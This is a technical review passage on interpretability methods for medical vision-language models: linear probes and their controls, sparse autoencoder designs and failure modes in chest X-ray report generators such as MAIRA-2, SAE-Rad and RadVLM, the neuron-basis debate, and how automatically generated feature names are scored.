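In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked yes-or-no questions about 432 chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined a pneumothorax. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model, and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical version of it, answered "no" every time. Linear probes on the same models' last layers, just before they answered, detected pneumothorax with AUROCs of 0.716 and 0.746. A model can therefore miss a finding every time while a probe on its activations scores only slightly below Harrison.Rad 1.5's weakest chest result, 0.776 for pleural effusion.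 Probes on two models that did detect pneumothorax scored higher, at 0.851 and 0.891.

In Kale and Bajwa's other dataset, ChestX-ray14, some information about the finding reached the output, but it was never strong enough to change the answer. They measured how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no" for each film. Ranking the films by this preference gave AUROCs of 0.586 for Qwen and 0.641 for HuatuoGPT, slightly better than the 0.545 and 0.613 from probes on the last layer. This complicates their description of the finding as suppressed at the output.

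A model could ignore information that a probe can read from its activations. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that two tasks can use the same features with different weights. For example, a model's output might depend on the sum of two numbers while a probe uses their difference. If the activation moves from (2, 2) to (3, 1), the probe's reading rises from 0 to 2, but the sum stays at 4, so the output does not change.

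*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in image encoders on MIMIC-CXR. The researchers removed the linear trace of a patient characteristic from the embeddings, trained new classifiers for ten findings and recorded how much performance fell. Sex could be predicted from the embeddings with an AUROC of 0.942, yet removing it lowered performance by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, at 0.774, but removing it lowered performance by 0.018, the most of the 24 characteristics. How strongly a characteristic was associated with a finding in the patient population explained about half of the variation in these losses. A direction for pulmonary edema may therefore contain a good deal of information about whether the patient has heart failure. The losses were measured on classifiers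 trained for the study, so they don't show what a report generator uses either.

A low probe score can also mislead. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in simple images. They copied activations from one image's run into another's to see which ones changed the count. In the middle layers, copying the activations at the shapes' own patches changed the count, even though probes predicted it poorly from those patches. In the final layers, probes predicted the count from the same patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations there had no effect. Choosing a layer by its probe score, as Mall and colleagues did, may therefore miss the layer where the model uses the finding.

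### Controls for a high score

Controls can't establish that a report generator uses a direction, but they can show whether a high score reflects the finding or something easier.

One control is to train the same probe on random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced this for language models, along with a measure called selectivity:

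selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a probe with low selectivity may be relying on irrelevant structure. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than larger neural-network probes of similar accuracy, which is one reason to keep probes simple.

Shuffling the labels across all studies gives a control that mostly detects mistakes in the setup, because its AUROC on a fair held-out test is about 0.5. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a more informative control. Its probes predicted success from a language model's activations at different positions in its reasoning, and a probe could have scored well by recognizing the position alone. The control therefore shuffled labels only within each position, which preserved each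 position's success rate. The real probes still beat the control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another. For Harrison.Rad 1.5, the equivalent would be to shuffle each musculoskeletal label within each body part. The control's score would then show how much a probe gains from recognizing the body part.

Splitting the data by patient prevents another shortcut. The MIMIC-CXR films that Kim and colleagues used come from 60,518 patients, who average nearly four films each. If a random split puts one film of a patient in training and another in the test set, a probe can identify the patient by their ribs or pacemaker and repeat the label from training. Kim, Glocker, Kale and their coauthors all kept each patient's films on one side of the split. Mall and colleagues don't specify how they split their data, and they report no shuffled-label control.

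Choosing a layer requires held-out data separate from the test cases. Kale and Bajwa found that Qwen's best layer for pneumothorax on ChestX-ray14 scored 0.634. When they chose the layer without looking at the test cases, the score fell to 0.578. Nourbakhsh and colleagues avoided this problem in *MedProb* by choosing layers on a separate validation set.

None of these controls removes a companion finding such as a chest tube. To do that, Kale and Bajwa rescored their probes after dropping the positive ChestX-ray14 films with a visible tube. The AUROC for Lingshu, one of the two models that could detect pneumothorax, fell from 0.786 to 0.598, and for Qwen and HuatuoGPT it fell below 0.5. Only 92 positive films remained, and a model had identified the tubes, so the exact figures are uncertain. Kale and Bajwa treat the films with radiologists' outlines as the decisive test because the outline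 proves that the pneumothorax is still there. But a patient can have both a visible pneumothorax and a tube, so the probes may have been using tubes on those films too.

Probing the image encoder's raw output as a baseline shows how much of a probe's score comes from the report generator's own processing. *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression* (2026) describes a chest CT generator built on a frozen image encoder. Probes for 18 findings reached an average F1 of 0.447 on the encoder's raw output and 0.495 on the image tokens that the language model receives, so most of the information the probes could read was already in the encoder's output. In a separate test on 304 scans, replacing a patient's image tokens with another patient's cut the written reports' F1 from 0.222 to 0.122. This shows that the language model uses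 the image tokens, but not which directions within them it uses.

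## Learning a dictionary of features without labels

A probe can only detect a finding that researchers have chosen and labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of candidate directions at once from recorded activations, without labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each one responds to. This can reveal patterns nobody thought to label, such as RadVLM's stock ending. But nothing in the training refers to findings, so no direction is guaranteed to match one.

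### Encoder, decoder and penalty

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a list of strengths, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

h = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · h + b_dec

Here x is the activation, h is the list of strengths and x̂ is the reconstruction. The W's are tables of weights, the b's are offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one dictionary feature, and the matching number in h is that feature's strength on this input. The reconstruction is therefore the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a fixed offset. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has numbers.

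Training adjusts the weights and offsets to reduce a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy every activation perfectly by mixing hundreds of meaningless directions. Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly.

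In the earlier example with three arrows in two dimensions, suppose each finding on the film adds its arrow at strength 4, and an SAE has learned the three arrows exactly. The SAE uses them in both the encoder and the decoder, with offsets of zero and λ = 1.

| Findings on the film | Activation | Strengths (effusion, cardiomegaly, pneumothorax) | Reconstruction | Error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
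| Effusion | (4, 0) | 4, 0, 0 | (4, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| Effusion and cardiomegaly | (2, 3.46) | 2, 2, 0 | (1, 1.73) | 4 | 4 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the raw readings are 4, −2 and −2, and ReLU removes the two negative ones. In the second row, the SAE identifies the right two findings but at half strength, so it recovers only half of the activation. In the last row, the arrows for the three findings cancel before the activation reaches the SAE, so it misses all three even though its reconstruction is perfect and its loss is the lowest possible.

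A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary's features are meaningful. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, found the same problem with real scans. They trained SAEs on the outputs of image encoders for about 910,000 CT and MRI slices. The encoders included BiomedParse, a biomedical model, and an untrained copy of it with random weights. The best SAE on the untrained copy explained 91.5% of the variance in its output, within the range for the trained version (89.0% to 94.1%). But classifiers that used the untrained copy's features to identify anatomy reached an AUROC of at most 0.651, compared with about 0.82 for the best SAE on the trained version. The scans excluded disease, so the study didn't test whether the features could identify findings.

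### Shrinkage, and four designs that respond to the penalty's problems

The penalty has a side effect. In the first row of the table, the SAE could lower its loss by giving the effusion a strength of 3.5 instead of 4. The error would rise from 0 to 0.25, but the penalty would fall from 4 to 3.5. For a single active feature with a direction of length one and a true strength a, the loss is (a − h)² + λh, which is lowest at:

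h = a − λ/2

Every feature's strength comes out too low by the same amount, and a feature with a true strength below λ/2 disappears. Multiplying all the strengths by a constant afterwards can't correct this, because a weak feature loses a larger share of its strength than a strong one. In a radiology model, the features that disappear could be the ones for faint findings.

Training can also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving the encoder's output and doubling the length of the decoder's directions. To prevent this, researchers can hold each direction at length one, or multiply each strength by the length of its direction before adding it to the penalty. Abdulaal and colleagues used the second method in SAE-Rad, their SAE for Rad-DINO's class token.

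**Gated SAEs** compute whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is. The penalty applies only to the gate, which determines whether the feature is active, so it no longer pulls the strengths down. The gate's own values must also reconstruct the activation, which keeps the gate accurate. SAE-Rad uses a version of this design. Abdulaal and colleagues compared it with an ungated SAE of the same size, using only one setting of each. The gated SAE explained more of the variance (84.3% against 81.3%) with fewer active features per image (13.6 against 15.7).

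**TopK SAEs** drop the penalty, so the loss no longer shrinks the feature strengths. Instead, they keep the k largest strengths for each input and set the rest to zero. Their weakness is that they use the same number of features for every input, whether it comes from a normal film or an intensive care film full of devices.

**BatchTopK SAEs** relax that limit by making k an average over a batch of inputs. Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two tokens, one with feature strengths 9, 8, 7 and 1 and the other with 3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. TopK keeps 9 and 8 from the first token and 3 and 0.5 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall: 9, 8, 7 and 3. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so a film's features don't depend on which other films are processed with it. Wesp and colleagues estimated this threshold from the smallest strengths kept during training.

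**Matryoshka SAEs** train several dictionaries nested inside one another. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors from using the first m₁ features, the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. Because the first group must also reconstruct activations alone, it tends to learn broad, common features and leave the detail to later groups. Wesp and colleagues nested dictionaries of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 features. For BiomedParse, the median feature in the first group was active on roughly 40,000 images, compared with 1,200 in the last.

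Bouzid and colleagues combined Matryoshka and BatchTopK for MAIRA-2 but accidentally reversed the order of the group sizes. The first group should have been the smallest, with 1,024 features, but it contained 8,192, half of the dictionary. They report that this seems to have made the features slightly less interpretable overall. The features still partly followed the intended order, since among those listed for steering, features from the first half of the dictionary were generally active much more often than those from the second half. In a sample of 500,000 tokens, some from the first half were active on as many as 135,961, while most from the second half were active on fewer than 3,000.

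### Three SAEs for chest X-ray models

| | SAE-Rad | MAIRA-2 | RadVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Rad-DINO class token (768 numbers) | Decoder layer 15 (4,096 numbers) | Ten decoder layers (4,096 numbers each) |
| Training data | 239,931 frontal films | 34.7 million tokens from 158,555 examples | Report tokens from 3,000 studies |
| Design | Gated, with a penalty | Matryoshka with BatchTopK | TopK |
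| Dictionary features | 49,152 | 16,384 | 32,768 per layer |
| Active features | 13.6 per image on average | 256 per token on average | Up to 64 per token |
| Reconstruction | 84.3% of variance explained | No figure reported | Cosine similarity of 0.969–0.985 at the four edited layers |
| Dead features | None | No figure reported | 77–85% at the four edited layers |

Abdulaal and colleagues chose SAE-Rad's size by its effect on reports. Their system writes a report from the names of an image's active features, so they trained SAEs of three sizes, each in a sparser and a denser version, and scored the resulting reports with a sentence-level F1:

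| Dictionary features | Sparser version | Denser version |
|---|---|---|
| 24,576 | 29.5 | 30.2 |
| 49,152 | 33.8 | 29.7 |
| 98,304 | 32.2 | 29.6 |

They suggest that features in a small dictionary are too coarse, while those in a large one are too fine for the reports to describe. They also conclude that denser SAEs do worse, but this holds only for the two larger sizes. These scores depend on the naming and writing steps as well as the SAE. A larger dictionary might represent the films better and still score lower because a language model named its features badly.

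For MAIRA-2's dictionary, Bouzid and colleagues tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 features for each of the activation's 4,096 numbers. The largest dictionary gave the best reconstruction, but they chose a factor of 4, or 16,384 features, as a compromise between reconstruction, sparsity and the work of having a language model name every feature. (Their table of settings lists a factor of 8, which doesn't match that total.) Checking each name took up to 200 examples, so the chosen dictionary needed up to about 3.3 million checks, and the largest would have needed up to about 13 million. A smaller dictionary has less room for rare findings, so MAIRA-2 might represent tuberculosis, for example, even if the dictionary has no feature for it.

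The researchers studying MAIRA-2 tried between 32 and 256 active features and chose 256, which gave the best reconstruction and the fewest dead features. More active features nearly always improve reconstruction, so choosing by reconstruction tends to select the largest number tried. More active features also make interpretation harder, because understanding what MAIRA-2 represents at one word means examining about 256 features, compared with about 14 for a whole film in SAE-Rad. Wesp and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared 32 settings for DINOv3, a general image encoder. The setting they selected ranked first for how consistently its features matched particular organs, but eleventh for how much classification performance it preserved.

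For RadVLM, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used 32,768 features with 64 active, and acknowledge that they haven't fully characterized how these settings interact with model size. Training the SAEs for all ten layers took less than one GPU-hour.

We can't use the reconstruction figures in the comparison to rank the SAEs because they mix two different measures. Explained variance measures how well an SAE captures the differences between inputs, while cosine similarity also reflects how well it captures what all the inputs have in common. If half of the activations were (10, 1) and half (10, −1), an SAE that always returned (10, 0) would have a cosine similarity of 0.995 while explaining none of the variance. RadVLM's SAE could therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.969 or better and still lose much of the detail that distinguishes one finding from another.

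A more demanding test is to put the reconstruction back into the model and examine the model's output. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues blended an edited reconstruction into RadVLM's residual stream, performance fell sharply once the reconstruction made up a quarter or more of the mixture. They switched to adding only the change from their edit, which leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error. The part of the activation that these SAEs miss therefore seems to matter for writing the report.

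### How training goes wrong

#### Dead features

A dead feature is one that is never active. Under TopK, a feature that is never in the top k doesn't affect the reconstruction, so training doesn't correct it and it can stay dead. At the four layers that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues edited in RadVLM, this left only about 5,000 to 7,400 of 32,768 features live. The small training set probably contributed, since MAIRA-2's SAE was trained on more than 20 times as many tokens. Bouzid and colleagues also added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. They counted a feature as dead after 100,000 tokens without activity.

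Abdulaal and colleagues report no dead features in SAE-Rad, but they count a feature as live if it is active on even one image in the dataset. They trained for 200,000 steps with 2,048 images per step, so the SAE processed each image about 1,700 times. With 13.6 active features per image, the average feature is active on about 66 images. Some must be active on far fewer, which leaves little evidence of what they represent.

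One of MAIRA-2's features was active on 99.3% of sampled tokens, so it is nearly useless for telling one X-ray from another.

#### One finding split over several features

A large dictionary can have separate features for different versions of the same finding, such as small and large effusions, which lets the SAE match each version more closely with one active feature. Bouzid and colleagues noticed seven apparent repetitions among the 61 MAIRA-2 features with the highest-scoring descriptions. Two features had descriptions of atelectasis, and two had the same description of a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the muscle below the lungs).

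Splitting makes a good dictionary look worse when researchers check one feature at a time. Suppose 100 films show an effusion, and two features each respond to a different 50 of them and to nothing else. Each feature has perfect precision but a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. Counting a film as positive when either feature is active raises the F1 to 1. Splitting can also weaken the effect of an ablation, because removing one feature leaves the other in place.

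Two features with the same description may not be duplicates, because the language model may have missed a real difference between them. Comparing their directions and the films on which each is active would help determine whether they are duplicates.

#### Absorption and merging

Absorption is harder to notice. A broad feature seems to represent a finding but does not activate on certain cases, because a narrower feature activates instead. Suppose the model represents an effusion as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the fluid is loculated, meaning trapped in pockets. A loculated effusion then has the activation (1, 1). The SAE could describe it with two features, "effusion" and "loculated", at strength 1 each, for a penalty of 2. Or it could use one "loculated effusion" feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) and strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favors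 the one with the lower penalty. Under TopK, using one feature instead of two leaves room for another active feature.

The "effusion" feature is then active on ordinary effusions and inactive on loculated ones, even though the model represents an effusion in both cases. Anyone using that feature to monitor for effusions would miss the loculated ones. Researchers can look for absorption by taking the labelled effusions on which the feature is inactive and checking whether any feature that is active on them has a direction that partly overlaps with the "effusion" feature's direction.

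For the same reason, training can merge separate findings that often occur together. Heart failure can cause both an enlarged heart and pleural effusions, and using one feature for the pair keeps fewer features active than using one for each. One of MAIRA-2's features, active on 11% of sampled tokens, is described as covering congestion, cardiomegaly and pleural effusion. It may be a merged feature, or it may represent heart failure, which a cardiologist would consider a single concept.

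Matryoshka training should reduce absorption. If "loculated effusion" is in a later group, the first group has to reconstruct a loculated effusion without it, so the broad "effusion" feature needs to be active. The full dictionary uses the same strengths, so the broad feature stays active there too. The reversed group sizes probably weakened this protection in MAIRA-2, because a first group of 8,192 features has room for both the broad feature and the narrow one. Bouzid and colleagues list splitting, absorption and merging among the possible reasons for their limited success in steering reports, but they don't measure how common each is.

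#### Different features from different runs

An SAE starts from random weights, and more than one dictionary can fit the same activations about equally well. If the dictionary has room for two effusion features, one training run might separate left from right, and another might separate small from large. Finding a "left effusion" feature therefore doesn't show that the report generator relies more on side than on size.

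Researchers can check which features reappear across runs by training the SAE several times with different random seeds and matching each feature to the one with the most similar direction in every other run. The published results for the three SAEs appear to come from one run per setting, so it is unclear how many of their features would reappear. A feature that appears in only one run may still be useful for detecting a finding, but it is poor evidence of how the model itself separates the information in an image.

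### Whether a dictionary is needed

All of these problems come from studying a second model instead of the first. Researchers turned to dictionaries because single neurons seemed unreadable, a view that two groups challenged in late 2026.

In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic examples of neurons with unrelated jobs. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find one of those examples. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a general language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and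 newer models.

On this account, much of the apparent muddle comes from neurons that gain related functions as they develop. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Someone who saw only the strongest examples might call these unrelated. Cammarata also acknowledges that the percentages depend on the threshold below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one function.

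Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide the experiments behind part of this argument in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In a related Qwen model, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each pass, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Another model used written descriptions of neurons to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, although the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task easier. The researchers accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

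Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. It found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" both times.

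There are still good reasons to use dictionaries. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. If a report generator's effusion signal is similarly spread out, a single dictionary feature could summarize it more conveniently than a long list of neurons. Their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

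The number of neurons involved is another obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons grew about twentyfold. The 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept came from a model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. MAIRA-2's decoder doesn't, so its share would probably be closer to Gemma's.

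None of this work used a radiology report generator. The neurons it studied are hidden units inside a layer, and each one adds its own fixed direction to the residual stream. The radiology SAEs instead take as input either the residual stream, where each of the 4,096 numbers is a sum of many such contributions, or Rad-DINO's class token, which is an output of the encoder. Being able to interpret each hidden unit would not make each of these numbers interpretable. The channels in the ten-channel CT probe are also outputs, so finding that one of them tracked five findings doesn't count against the case for neurons.

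A fair comparison in MAIRA-2 would measure how well the best hidden neuron up to layer 15, the best SAE feature and the best probe direction track the same labelled findings on held-out films. The neurons would need no dictionary training, but there are far more of them than SAE features, so naming them all would take more work. If one neuron tracked pleural effusion as well as the best SAE feature, researchers could study that finding without an SAE.

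## Naming features and scoring the names

A probe's direction can be named after its label, but a dictionary feature comes with only a record of the inputs that activated it, so someone has to work out what those inputs have in common. MAIRA-2's dictionary is too large to go through by hand, so Bouzid and colleagues had a language model name the features and then test the names.

### From examples to a name

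The full procedure has three steps:

1. Collect inputs on which the feature is strongly active and inputs on which it is silent, meaning that its strength is zero.
2. Show both sets to a language model and ask for a short description of what distinguishes the active ones.
3. Give a language model the description and some new inputs, ask which ones fit, and compare its answers with the feature's actual activity.

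Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced this version of the third step, which they called detection, in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They argue that a good description should work as a classifier that separates inputs where the feature is active from inputs where it isn't. In an older test, simulation, a model predicts the feature's strength at every token. Simulation costs at least five times as much to run, and researchers often ran it only on inputs where the feature was active.

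SAE-Rad uses a shorter procedure. For each feature, Abdulaal and colleagues took the ten films that activated it most strongly and gave the radiologists' reports on them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model. They asked the model for one specific description of what the feature detects, joining several elements with "and" if necessary and avoiding "or".

| | SAE-Rad | MAIRA-2 |
|---|---|---|
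| Naming model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
| Active examples | Reports on the 10 most active films | 25 token positions from the top tenth of activations |
| Silent examples | None | 25 token positions |
| New examples for testing each name | None | 200 where possible |

Without silent examples, where the feature is inactive, the naming model can't distinguish what is specific to a feature from what is common across reports. In a published sample of Claude's reasoning, six of the first seven reports mention an enlarged heart, three of those six also mention a calcified aorta, and one of the seven mentions neither. Both conditions are common in older patients, so the feature might track the heart, the aorta or something else about an aging chest. Reports on films that show an enlarged heart but don't activate the feature would help to decide.

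For MAIRA-2, Bouzid and colleagues drew examples from 500,000 token positions and divided them by patient, so that no patient supplied both naming and test examples. Each naming example consisted of the text up to one token, with that token in double square brackets, followed by the next 100 characters and an activation level from 0 to 9. A placeholder tag replaced each image. They asked GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, for the shortest explanation of the feature it could produce. For the test, GPT-4o received the explanation and one new example at a time, and answered 1 if the example had the described property and 0 if not.

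The extra 100 characters make the names harder to interpret, because GPT-4o could see and describe words that the feature couldn't respond to. Showing GPT-4o these words may still be useful when the feature helps to produce the next words. Including 100 characters gave slightly better scores than including 0, 10 or 250.

### What MAIRA-2's scores mean

The detection score is the F1 score of the 1-or-0 answers. Bouzid and colleagues obtained names for 16,299 features, or 99.5% of the dictionary. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and about 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. Recall was consistently higher than precision, so the names tended to fit too many examples.

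Bouzid and colleagues describe 0.5 as random performance, which is what a coin flip would get on a balanced test. But a scorer can ignore the examples and do better. If it answers "active" at random with probability q, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is q, which gives:

F1 = q / (q + 0.5)

A coin flip (q = 0.5) scores 0.5, and answering "active" every time (q = 1) scores 0.67. The table compares these strategies with four invented names on 100 active and 100 silent examples.

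| Strategy or name | Active examples accepted | Silent examples accepted | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Always "active" | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Vague name | 90 | 70 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Broad name | 100 | 66 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 67% |
| Narrow name | 30 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 65% |
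| Good name | 85 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 85% |

A score between 0.5 and 0.67 is therefore no evidence that a name is right. Even 0.75 is a lenient cutoff, because a name can reach it while fitting two thirds of the silent examples. The names of the 61 features above 0.85 are better supported, since a name with that score can fit at most 35 of the 100 silent examples.

The narrow name produces no false positives and is more accurate than the vague one, yet its F1 score is below 0.5. Some of the 7,500 low-scoring features may have names like this, but the pattern of high recall suggests that few do. F1 lies between precision and recall, so if a name scores below 0.5 and its recall is higher than its precision, its precision must be below 0.5. On a balanced test, such a name fitted more silent examples than active ones.

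These baselines change when a feature is rare. Bouzid and colleagues couldn't always find 100 active test examples. With 20 active and 100 silent examples, answering "active" every time would score only 0.29. A high score is then harder to get by default, but it also depends on fewer cases. The researchers found no correlation between this imbalance and the scores.

A more informative baseline would score each feature again using another feature's name. This would show how often a plausible phrase about chest X-rays fits by accident, including matches caused by any GPT-4o bias toward "yes" answers.

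#### Weak activations

The test also leaves out most of a feature's range, because Bouzid and colleagues took their active examples from the top fifth of activations. Paulo and colleagues took ten test examples from each tenth of the activation distribution. They found that names written from only the strongest examples were specific and good at ruling out inputs that don't activate the feature, but failed more often on weaker activations. That failure would be hard to see in a test that uses only strong activations. Such a test would also favor names written from strong examples, which Bouzid and colleagues preferred because they worked slightly better than names written from the whole range.

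This could matter if faint findings produce weak activations. A feature's name could then be right for large effusions but wrong for the small ones, which a report generator is more likely to miss.

#### Repeating the test

A feature's score can also depend on which examples researchers draw. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated four kinds of scoring on features from two general language models. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. For detection scoring, this share was 75% and 85% in the two models when the researchers changed the model that wrote the names, but 18% and 7% when they drew different active examples. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict.

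Average scores moved much less. Across four text collections, the mean detection score in one model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. These averages are AUROC values, so they are not comparable with MAIRA-2's F1 scores. If MAIRA-2 behaves similarly, the 1.8% figure is more dependable than the list of 288 features behind it. Bouzid and colleagues list two scores for some names, such as 0.93 and 0.88 for one about the word "however".

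Detection was still the steadiest of the four methods. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 descriptions, and the ratings correlated moderately with detection scores (rank correlation 0.59). They correlated more strongly (0.69) with scores from fuzzing, which marks particular tokens and tests whether the marks are in the right place. But van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing unreliable under every change they tried, including rewording the description.

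### Vague names and easy comparisons

Seventeen MAIRA-2 features share the name "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", with a score of 0.50. MAIRA-2's instruction often includes a request for such a comparison, so the name fits a large share of inputs whether or not the feature is active. The naming prompt didn't include an option for "no pattern", so a generic name may often mean that GPT-4o found none. A low score doesn't show that a feature is meaningless, because the feature may track something real that GPT-4o didn't identify, or it may mix several concepts that no short phrase covers.

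The form of the test may also explain why recall exceeds precision. The scoring prompt asks whether the text has the described property, not whether the feature would be active at a particular token. If the test examples contain all the preceding text, as the naming examples do, one mention of an effusion in the earlier report could make "pleural effusion" fit every later token in that study, even if the feature is active at only a few of them.

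Random silent examples cause a different problem because they can let an overly broad name score well. Suppose a feature responds only to loculated effusions but is named "pleural effusion". If 15 of 100 random silent examples mention an effusion, the name fits all 100 active examples and those 15, for an F1 of 0.93. If the researchers instead choose 100 silent examples that all mention ordinary effusions, the same name scores 0.67, no better than always answering "active". Silent examples that closely resemble the active ones are called hard negatives.

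Hard negatives can also separate things that occur together, such as a pneumothorax and the chest tube that drains it. Bouzid and colleagues suggest hard negatives as an improvement but didn't try them.

In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) used contrasting images to name units in image models. For each image that strongly activated a unit, they found the most similar image on which the unit's activation was below its average. They measured similarity with CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space. They then showed both sets to a vision-language model and asked what the strongly activating images had that the others lacked. These names were more specific and matched the units' behavior better than names based on the strongly activating images alone.

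They also used the pairs to choose between candidate names. The method removes from each active image's vector some of what it shares with its counterpart:

adjusted vector = active − γ × (active · contrast) × contrast

The dot means multiplying numbers in the same positions and adding the products, and γ sets how much of the shared part to remove, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The method then picks the name whose text vector best matches the adjusted vectors, averaged over the pairs with more weight on stronger activations.

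In a simplified radiology example, each film has a vector of two numbers, the first for pneumothorax and the second for a chest tube. An active film has the vector (0.8, 0.6), so "pneumothorax" is the better match. Its counterpart shows a pneumothorax but no tube and has the vector (1, 0). With γ = 1, the adjustment subtracts 0.8 from the active film's first number, leaving (0, 0.6), and the name changes to "chest tube".

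If the shared content overlaps with the right concept, removing all of it can also remove part of that concept, so Bouanani and colleagues left γ adjustable. They tested the method on everyday photographs and skin-lesion images, and in the latter it brought out patterns linked to malignancy that the usual names had obscured. For chest X-rays, the results would depend heavily on the similarity measure. If it matched films by body shape or camera angle, the counterparts would remove the wrong things.

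### Letting the naming model see the film

Bouzid and colleagues gave GPT-4o only text because earlier studies had questioned how well related models read chest X-rays. As a result, GPT-4o could name visual properties only if the text mentioned them. A feature for a rotated patient or an underexposed film would probably get a vague or wrong name.

The clearest failure concerns the image tokens. Two features are named for image tags in double square brackets, with scores of 0.91 and 0.88. Bouzid and colleagues had added the brackets, which were not in MAIRA-2's input, to show GPT-4o which token to consider. These features are presumably active at the last token of an image, where GPT-4o was given only a bracketed placeholder. If so, the names predict the features' activity very well without describing anything in the X-ray.

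A medical vision-language model such as MedGemma can process the images directly. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) applied MedGemma to a dictionary of features from MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and reports. For each feature, MedGemma named the concept shared by 15 of the images that activated it most and 15 that activated it moderately. It was then tested on distinguishing 30 new images that activated the feature from 30 that did not.

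Renzulli and colleagues found 21 distinct names with at least 70% accuracy, compared with two for MedCLIP's original units. The most accurate name, at 82%, described severe pulmonary edema with trapped air and air under the skin. The comparison favors the dictionary because it had 8,192 features, while MedCLIP's output has 512 units. Even without the 30% of features that were dead, the dictionary had about 11 times as many chances. Guessing on 60 images reaches 70% accuracy about once in 750 attempts, so if they tested all of the roughly 5,700 live features, about eight would reach 70% by luck.

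The full distribution of scores is better evidence. High accuracies were more common for dictionary features than for MedCLIP's units, and more common than in a control with the names shuffled among the features. This second difference shows that the names carry some information about their own features, though few carry much.

Some of MedGemma's names combine things that occur together, even though the model was given the film. One name describes a right-sided pneumothorax with air under the skin and several lines and tubes. Another combines a cardiac device with pulmonary edema. Renzulli and colleagues used random images on which the feature was silent, so the test would not penalize the extra parts.

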